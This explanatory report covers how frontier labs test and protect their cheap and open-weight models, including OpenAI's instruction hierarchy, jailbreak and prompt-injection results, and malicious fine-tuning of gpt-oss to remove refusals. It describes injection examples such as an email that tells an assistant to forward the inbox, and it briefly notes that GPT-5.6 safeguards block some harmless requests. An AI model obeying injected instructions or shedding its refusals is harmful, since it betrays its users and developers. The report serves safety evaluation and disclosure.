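# Low-priced and open-weight models from frontier AI labs: do they keep users, and do they keep safeguards?

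## Why AI labs sell cheap models and publish weights

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, rarely sell just one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a flagship and smaller models that are faster and cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a typical family: Sol is the flagship, Terra a lower-cost option, and Luna the fastest and cheapest. (A system card is the document in which a lab reports how it tested a model and what protections it applied.) Some labs also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Cheap models and open-weight models both compete with low-cost rivals, many of them Chinese. Both also raise a safety question, because the protections a lab builds for its flagship do not automatically carry over to them.

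### Tokens, prices and smaller models

Labs bill for the use of a model in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. List prices are usually written as $input/$output, meaning dollars per million input tokens (what the customer sends) and dollars per million output tokens (what the model writes). Summarizing a 3,000-word document in 300 words takes about 4,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, which costs 3 cents at $5/$25 and 0.3 cents at $0.50/$2.50. A firm with ten documents can ignore the difference, but a firm with a million would pay $30,000 at the higher price and $3,000 at the lower one.

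A smaller model is cheaper to run because it does less arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, generating one token takes about 2*N* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for that token. A model with a tenth of the active parameters therefore needs roughly a tenth of the computation. Labs mostly keep *N* secret for models they only sell access to, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a low list price reflects a low cost or a subsidy.

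A lab can make a low-priced model by training a smaller network from scratch or by quantizing an existing one, which means storing its parameters with less numerical precision. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The lab collects many prompts, has the larger model answer them, throws out the bad answers, and trains the small model to predict the rest token by token. In another version, the lab trains the small model to match the larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token in the larger model's answer.

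Distillation passes on whatever is in the training answers. A small model can learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data includes the larger model's refusals, but if the prompts are all mathematics problems, it learns mathematics. So a cheap model distilled from a carefully trained one may not have had the same safety training. Labs also tend to be vague about which models they distilled from. Anthropic (2026), for instance, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data of Claude Haiku 5.5, its current small model, without naming the models.

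### Why sell something cheap?

The retention argument is that customers have less reason to leave a supplier that also meets their simple needs cheaply. Suppose the firm with the documents already uses a lab's flagship model for legal research. If the lab sells nothing cheaper, the firm will probably buy its summaries elsewhere, which means opening an account with a rival, putting the rival through a security review and writing code for its service. After that, moving the legal research too takes little extra work. If the original lab sells a cheap model, the firm doesn't need to set up the rival's service in the first place.

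One weakness in the argument is that switching may be easy. Many providers accept requests in nearly the same format, and a customer who came for a low price can leave for a lower one. A cheap model can also replace some use of the lab's own flagship. The price cuts of 2026 offer some evidence on which effect is stronger.

Low-cost rivals became a strategic concern for American labs in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek listed R1 at $0.55/$2.19, while OpenAI listed o1 at $15/$60, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, in this case by training existing open-weight models on R1's outputs. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market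 value. Investors thought good AI might need far fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. The more immediate problem for the labs was that customers now had a cheap alternative to a premium product and could run it without any lab's permission.

Labs would sell small models even without this pressure. Free users bring in little or no revenue, and small models make them cheaper to serve. Small models also let a lab or its customers divide work between models. Anthropic built Haiku 5.5 for high-volume jobs such as summarization, browser use and "subagents", which are helper models that handle parts of a larger model's task. OpenAI also lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model, because the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block some harmless requests.

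Customers can run a model with published weights on their own machines or rent it from any company that hosts it, and they owe the lab nothing, whereas a lab that sells access keeps the model on computers that it or a partner controls. The retention argument is therefore much weaker for published weights. To keep users, the lab can rely only on developers' familiarity with its formats and tools, and hope that they will pay for something bigger later. Publishing weights also lets the lab reach organizations that can't send their data to an outside company, and it gives developers an alternative to building on Chinese models.

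### Safeguards in the model and around it

Model-level safeguards are protections that a lab trains into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Service-level safeguards are protections that the provider runs around the model, such as account bans, identity checks and classifiers (separate programs that label prompts, outputs or a model's internal activity as safe or unsafe).

GPT-5.6 has safeguards both in the model's training and in separate systems that monitor its use. If someone asks it for working malware, its training may lead it to refuse. If it starts to comply, and the model is Sol or Terra, activation classifiers monitor its internal activity as it writes and can stop the answer midway. For certain conversations, another system scans the output and blocks it in real time. Automated systems also check across conversations for patterns that no single message would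 reveal. OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluation, which uses prompts written to get around refusals, on the model alone, and notes that the classifiers in the real product make attacks much harder.

Published weights contain only the model, not the classifiers, which are separate programs on the provider's servers. No prompts reach the lab, so it has nothing to scan and no accounts to ban. A responsible company that downloads the model can add its own classifiers, but nobody can make an irresponsible one do so. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals by training it further. OpenAI's policy therefore calls for fine-tuning as part of the tests if the lab is going to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

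### Which models the labs' policies require them to test

Each of the three big labs has written a policy on severe risks that uses capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must have stronger safeguards. The policies differ in how they treat a model that is not the lab's best.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the lab tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards against severe harm before release, where severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI must test every frontier model it plans to release, and test again if publishing the weights would make its earlier reports no longer applicable. It must test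 distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

That footnote has limited reach in 2026, because it exempts only models derived from those rated below High, and OpenAI's flagships no longer qualify. OpenAI treats Sol, Terra and Luna all as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It is also moving away from the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI considers the framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds, designating Astra as the lab's first model at the Critical level.

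Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models, including cheap ones, though Anthropic may analyze similar models as a group. A new model requires a separate analysis at release only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public. A small model will almost never meet that condition, though Anthropic does publish system cards for its small models. For models that could help a person with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections, the stricter of two sets of safeguards it has used for released models. These include classifiers, work to find jailbreaks, and measures against theft of the weights.

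Google's rule depends most openly on whether a model is at the frontier. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company makes a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To decide this, Google considers factors such as a version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. Google "may" run the same check on models that are not at the frontier, but it doesn't have to. The framework also leaves a lot to judgment on open weights. Even for a model that has reached a threshold, Google can accept weaker security if it finds that the benefits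 of open release outweigh the risks.

All three labs also allow themselves to consider what rivals do, which matters for products that exist partly to compete with less protected models. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google can treat weak protections on similar public models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

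### Do protections spread, or thin out?

One hopeful argument for cheap models is that they keep price-sensitive users behind a careful lab's refusals and classifiers, when many of those users would otherwise end up with a model that nobody monitors. Extending these protections to a cheap model may not take much extra work. OpenAI thinks most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those already in place for earlier ones. Before the GPT-5.6 launch, it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and a lab can apply much of what it learns from such a search to its next cheaper model.

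The gloomier explanation is that labs have a financial reason to skimp on safeguards for cheap models. Classifiers use computing power on every request, and a cheap model earns little per request to pay for them. According to Constantin, OpenAI's newest monitoring, which samples every token during training runs on its most capable models and whenever Astra uses tools, adds about 20% to compute. If answering a request costs a lab *c* in computing power, the lab would lose money at that rate on any request priced below 1.2*c*. A simple filter on a cheap model should cost much less than this intensive monitoring, but it would still reduce profit. A lab that also believes small models aren't dangerous has a reason to skimp on testing too.

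How far that belief holds depends on the risk. If a lab has shown that its best model can't help build a new kind of weapon, a clearly weaker model probably can't either, and the lab would learn little from repeating its most expensive tests. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at some tasks. Haiku 5.5 did better than the much larger Claude Opus 5 on one part of one biology test, which was to predict the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions. The inference is even less reliable for a model's behavior than for its abilities. Anthropic notes that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend. A low price also helps attackers, because the same budget buys more attempts.

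Haiku 5.5 gives some support to both accounts. Anthropic released it with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, but because the model is not at the frontier, Anthropic measured its abilities in those areas only with automated tests, not with human experts and participants. In a separate test without added safeguards, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, compared with 81.0% for the stronger Opus 5.5. But it was easier to hijack through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would hide most of these differences, so it helps to ask four separate questions about every cheap or open-weight model.

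1. Was this model itself tested, or did the lab rely on results from a larger or earlier one?
2. Did it get the same safety training as the flagship? Similar refusal rates are evidence of this, but a shared name or ancestry is not.
3. Does it run behind the same monitoring, including the classifiers, the blocking and the checks across conversations?
4. Can the lab still act after release? With a model on its own servers it can tighten a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model altogether. With published weights it can release a better version, but it can't take back the copies that people already have.

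## GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's other small models of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini on July 18, 2024, and the same day replaced GPT-3.5 with it in ChatGPT for Free, Plus and Team users. Developers paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, over 60% less than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In its launch post, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), OpenAI said the cost per token had fallen 99% since text-davinci-003, a weaker model from 2022.

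OpenAI compared GPT-4o mini with two American rivals, Google's Gemini Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and didn't mention a Chinese model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o mini scored 82.0%, against 77.9% for Flash and 73.8% for Haiku. Its lead was wider on HumanEval, a coding test, where it scored 87.2%, against 71.5% for Flash and 75.9% for Haiku. OpenAI also faced competition for its more expensive models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overtaken GPT-4o within weeks of GPT-4o's release that spring, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4o mini*.

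### What OpenAI promised about safety

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o mini had the "same safety mitigations built-in as GPT‑4o, which we carefully assessed" with automated and human evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. It's unclear whether "which" refers to the mitigations or to GPT-4o. OpenAI also wrote that more than 70 outside experts, in fields such as social psychology and misinformation, had tested GPT-4o, and that their insights had helped improve both models. It didn't say that any of them had tested GPT-4o mini, and its post contains capability scores for the smaller model but no safety scores.

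In the launch post, OpenAI gave at best a general assurance that it had tested GPT-4o mini itself. It was more specific about training, where it described filtering the data and then using human feedback to align the model's answers with its policies, as it did for its other models. It also promised to keep monitoring how people used GPT-4o mini, but didn't compare that monitoring to GPT-4o's. OpenAI could still change or withdraw the model, but it planned to let developers fine-tune it within days, so customers could soon alter the behavior OpenAI had trained.

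The cheap GPT-4o mini was ahead in one respect, as the first model in OpenAI's API (the service through which developers use its models) to be trained in the "instruction hierarchy".

### How the instruction hierarchy works

An application that uses a language model usually mixes text from several sources. The developer writes a system message with the rules, the user types requests, and tools such as web search bring in text that strangers wrote. Markers separate these parts, but in early 2024 models tended to give instructions the same weight wherever they came from. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. In one of their examples, a user asks an email assistant to read out the latest message. The message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the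 sender, and the assistant does it.

Their remedy was to rank the sources of instructions, with system messages at the top, then user messages, then text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For instance, a user can still ask a developer's car sales bot to speak Spanish. If instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. Training a model to obey only system messages would be an easy way to stop prompt injection, but the resulting chatbot wouldn't do what its users ask.

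The training data therefore had to teach the model to follow some instructions and ignore others. To create examples of compatible instructions, the researchers had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. They placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to respond as if it had received the complete request.

OpenAI researchers trained the model to respond to conflicting instructions as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to become a greeting bot and output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs in that instruction. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it whenever an instruction it planted in search results confused the target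 model. They then trained the target to give the answer it would have given without the planted text.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version that had similar fine-tuning but no hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on all the main attack tests, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the system message. They had deliberately excluded some attacks from the training data, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords, and robustness to these improved by up to 34%. This is decent evidence that the model had learned something more general than how to resist the attacks it was trained on. Describing the ranking in the system message, without the training, worked much less well.

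The drawbacks were modest. The trained model kept its general capabilities but did worse on two sets of harmless prompts that the researchers had designed to trip it up, one of questions about the system message and the other of requests that looked like jailbreaks. The method also taught the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using a tool, even useful ones, and it covered only text. The researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

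All these numbers, however, describe GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that GPT-4o mini replaced, so outsiders had to find out how well the method worked in GPT-4o mini itself. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, spent a weekend testing it soon after the launch and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary". Simon Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* summarized Rehberger's finding as little impact on common forms of prompt injection. This finding is compatible with the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, because a defense can greatly reduce the success rate of a fixed set of attacks and still fail against a persistent attacker. Developers who want to protect private data have to worry about persistent attackers.

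### Why a cheap model got it first

New safeguards don't always reach a lab's flagship model first. In January 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it hadn't trained GPT-4o on the instruction hierarchy until after it published the o1 system card, so GPT-4o mini had this training months before the more expensive model. OpenAI didn't explain the order, but two things may have contributed. Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, was also one of the leads on GPT-4o mini. And OpenAI was pitching the model for customer support chatbots, where members of the public type directly into a developer's product and some of them will try to get it to break its rules.

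It also took a long time to work well in any model. By January 2025 OpenAI had moved to three ranks for the messages that people write, with system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, so that developers couldn't simply bypass the guardrails with their own messages. When OpenAI tested direct conflicts between messages of different ranks, GPT-4o followed the higher-ranked message 75% to 79% of the time, and the small reasoning model o3-mini did so 73% to 76% of the time.

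Later work on another small model, GPT-5 mini, had better results. In OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge*, further training raised the model's score on conflicts between system and user messages from 84% to 95%, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The retrained model also became slightly less appealing to talk to, with its win rate against o1 in chat comparisons falling from 71% to 66%. As of June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still described prompt injection as a documented weakness in nearly every setting where companies deploy language models.

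### o3-mini: a small model with a full report

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1. OpenAI had already opened a near-final version to outside attackers on January 4, in an online jailbreaking contest run by the security company Gray Swan. This suggests that, despite the timing, the release was not a hurried answer to a cheap rival.

In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) rated the model under the Preparedness Framework then in force, whose four levels were Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place.

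| Risk category | Rating of o3-mini |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low |
| Overall | Medium |

OpenAI based these ratings on tests of versions of o3-mini that it had trained to help even with dangerous requests, since refusals would have hidden what the model could do. It gave the same ratings to the version with safety training as a precaution.

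The first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for autonomy was a small one, so a lab that tested only its largest models would have missed this. It got the rating because of its skill at coding and research engineering. It still did poorly on tests of real machine learning research, and a High rating would have required doing well on them.

o3-mini mostly behaved more like o1 than like GPT-4o. On StrongReject, which measures how safely a model responds to the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques for each prompt, it scored 0.73 against GPT-4o's 0.37. Outside testers compared anonymous answers from the models side by side, using prompts they expected to cause trouble, and rated o3-mini about as safe as o1 and clearly safer than GPT-4o. In the Gray Swan contest, however, attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against o3-mini (3.6%) as against the larger, more expensive o1 (1.9%),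 and almost as often as against GPT-4o (4.0%).

OpenAI disclosed much more in these results than in its assurance about GPT-4o mini, and it also published system cards covering other small reasoning models. The September 2024 card covered o1-mini along with o1-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI published a joint card for o3 and the small o4-mini, and rated both below High in all three tracked categories of its revised framework.

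### GPT-4.1: a family without a system card

Earlier that week, on April 14, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano to developers. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* that nano was OpenAI's cheapest model yet. None of the three came with a system card. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate one because it was not a frontier model.

This argument has some merit. If o3 was more capable than GPT-4.1 and still fell below the High threshold, it would be surprising if GPT-4.1 exceeded it. Also, the framework's blanket testing rule covers only frontier models.

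Critics objected to the missing safety details, and the capability results supported their objection. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*, GPT-4.1 mini performed comparably to GPT-4o at 83% lower cost. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4o and had more than 70 outside experts examine it. A much cheaper model that does similar work may need a report just as much, since more people can afford to use it heavily, including for harm. OpenAI also decides for itself which of its models count as "frontier", and each new flagship makes it easier to exclude the next model down.

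A month later, on May 14, 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for everyone, including people on the free plan. It also opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public website with test scores for its models. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) treated the site as a step toward transparency after the criticism of the April release.

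GPT-4.1 avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time on standard requests for forbidden content and 86% of the time on harder ones. It scored 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks but only 0.23 on StrongReject, lower than GPT-4o mini (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*). When system and user messages conflicted, GPT-4.1 followed the system message 71% of the time.

So a stronger and newer model was easier to jailbreak on this test than a cheap one from the year before, and developers had been building on the newer model for a month before OpenAI published the score. OpenAI's "not a frontier model" argument doesn't resolve this, because a comparison with o3 is evidence about GPT-4.1's abilities much more than about its behavior. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, with similar results. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose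 jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both labs found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 susceptible to misuse, while reasoning models, including the small o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks better.

The scores in eWeek and VentureBeat were also for the full GPT-4.1. Free users got GPT-4.1 mini, for which VentureBeat reported only "similar safety standards". OpenAI kept control of the models after release. It retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though developers could still use them at that point.

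### Do only cheap models go without a report?

OpenAI's record from 2024 to early 2026 doesn't fit very well with the idea that labs skimp on reports for cheap models, although that would be a natural conclusion to draw from GPT-4.1.

| Model | Release | Place in the range | What OpenAI published about safety at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Cheap | A few paragraphs in the launch post |
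| o1-mini | September 2024 | Cheaper reasoning model | System card, shared with o1-preview |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Cheaper reasoning model | Its own system card |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | April 2025 | Mid-priced to very cheap | No system card |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Cheaper reasoning model | System card, shared with o3 |
| GPT-5 mini and nano versions | August 2025 | Cheap | Results in an appendix to the GPT-5 card |
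| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Most expensive | No card of its own |

The last two rows fit the theory least well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes evaluations of the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. But OpenAI didn't rerun its general safety evaluations for GPT-5 Pro, the premium setting.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pro cost $30/$180, twelve times as much as the standard model at $2.50/$15, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. The safety report that day was OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In March 2026, Mahajan and a co-author objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means state of the art) that what was probably the world's best model for many risky tasks had come out with no public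 safety results of its own. They had first noticed the issue with an earlier release. While testing another model, they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, but there were no official results to compare.

Commenters soon pointed out that Pro is probably not a separate model. It appears to run the same trained model several times in parallel and pick the best answer. OpenAI had given a similar reason in 2025, when it released o3-pro and referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. The authors added a prominent correction. They had thought from the start that GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers also stood between it and its users. But they still recommended that outsiders test such releases, because the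 complete system could do more than the model alone, which is presumably why OpenAI could charge so much for it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a related argument about o3-pro, saying that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should tell people so.

OpenAI more or less did that with its next release, though not as a direct reply to the post. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on April 23, 2026, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model with more parallel computation. OpenAI would generally treat the standard model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and test Pro separately where the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a close and often critical reader of system cards, thought this was fine in most cases.

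OpenAI's reasons for GPT-4.1 and for the Pro releases were similar, despite the difference in price. It judged that it already knew enough from a related model, which was a stronger model for GPT-4.1 and the same model with less computing power for Pro. That judgment can be wrong for both cheaper and more expensive models. GPT-4.1's jailbreak score showed unexpectedly weak behavior, and separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro show a gap in ability. On a set of basic biochemistry problems, Pro scored 39.3% and standard GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%. Another test used multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. When refusals were not counted as correct answers, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%.

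## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI could still correct a misjudgment about GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4 Pro because those models ran on its own servers, but publishing the gpt-oss weights gave up that option for the new models. Before publishing them, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them and measured how dangerous they were.

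gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, while gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI stored most of the parameters at just over 4 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single data-center chip with 80 GB of memory and the smaller runs on a computer with 16 GB, such as a good laptop. Both handle only text. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), that the larger model nearly matches o4-mini on core reasoning tests and that the smaller does about as well as o3-mini. It released both under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products.

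### Why OpenAI published the weights

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signaled the change in early 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, which Willison quoted, he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority.

At launch, OpenAI gave broader reasons. It said companies and governments could run open models on their own computers and adapt them, and smaller organizations could use them without the budget for proprietary ones. OpenAI also wanted models made in the US to help expand "democratic AI rails". Its launch post didn't mention China, but Altman spoke of "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". In *OpenAI publishes new open models*, heise online read this as an allusion to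 Chinese models. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) called the release "clearly a strategic response" to open competitors, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

Goldman also noticed that OpenAI declined to benchmark gpt-oss against the Chinese models and left that to outsiders. OpenAI did compare them in one area, dangerous biological knowledge, because part of its safety argument depended on the result.

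The release put little of OpenAI's paid business at risk. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components. In the launch post, OpenAI steered developers who wanted built-in tools or more than text to the models it hosts. It also made gpt-oss compatible with the interface for those hosted models, so developers who start with the free model can move to a paid one without rewriting much code.

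OpenAI had aimed to release the models in June, but Altman postponed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. In July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. BGR, in *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, quoted his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

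### How the released models behaved

OpenAI gave gpt-oss much the same safety training as its other reasoning models. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. It then trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and to follow the instruction hierarchy.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both models refused harmful requests about as well as o4-mini. On a jailbreak test, they scored within about two percentage points of o4-mini in every category. On a harder set of conversations that resemble real use, gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini in ten of eleven categories and did worse only on requests for help with violent crime.

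The instruction hierarchy, under which the model should follow the system message over the user, worked less well. In one test, the system message told the model not to output a phrase unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to trick the model into outputting it anyway. The hosted o4-mini resisted 91.7% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78.0%, and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%. OpenAI didn't know why the gpt-oss models did worse. It had promised developers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models", which is fair for refusals but overstates how well gpt-oss follows the instruction hierarchy. A developer who relies on a system message to restrict what users can do gets less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini, though the developer can train the model further to compensate.

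The model runs without monitoring unless whoever runs it adds some. OpenAI called its report a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems. It warned that some of those builders would need extra safeguards to match the ones around its hosted models.

### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

All these results describe gpt-oss as OpenAI released it. Earlier developers of open-weight models, such as Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, also estimated harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this approach has a basic flaw, because attackers can train the refusals away.

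One of OpenAI's tests requires long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. The public version of gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals, the model scored 62.5%, mostly from knowledge it already had.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found the same kind of gap in other open models. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and measured their dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking before and after. The difference grew with model size, so as open models improve, their refusal rates become a worse guide to how dangerous they are.

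OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss, which means training a model further to make it as dangerous as possible and then testing it. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. First they trained the model to stop refusing requests, without damaging its general abilities. Then they made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not release the resulting models.

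Few real attackers in August 2025 could have matched OpenAI's methods, so the study probably overestimates what most of them could have done then. It's less clear that the study found the most any attacker could do. The researchers acknowledged that they had fairly little specialist data, that they had used simple tools around the model, and that an attacker might gain something by adding back the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out.

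The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third risk category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. To reach the High level in that category, a model would have to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The researchers thought gpt-oss was far below that level and that a little more training wouldn't be enough to reach it. OpenAI did run its ordinary self-improvement tests, and o3 and o4-mini still performed better than gpt-oss.

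The researchers also didn't make a dangerous version of gpt-oss-20b. They focused on the larger model because it was more capable. That seems reasonable, but it means they relied on the larger model's results to assess the one most people can run at home.

### The biology results

For comparison, the researchers chose three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528 (an updated version of DeepSeek's R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past these models' refusals, according to its current online model card, but didn't train them further or give them web access. It also tested a version of o3 with web access and no refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

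Besides the long written answers, the main tests covered three kinds of practical knowledge. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn in a lab or from colleagues. In ProtocolQA, the model has to fix a mistake in a published lab procedure. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, has similar questions about procedures that scientists had used themselves and that aren't available online.

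| Scores in % | Tacit knowledge | Long written answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b without refusals | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained for biology, with web access | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
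| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3 without refusals, with web access | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The models did very well at writing about biology, and did far better than the experts on long answers. They were much worse at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. Even after OpenAI trained it for the purpose, gpt-oss answered only about 30 of the 108 questions in ProtocolQA, where the expert baseline corresponds to about 58. This weakness is somewhat reassuring, because a novice trying to make a pathogen would presumably run into many failed experiments.

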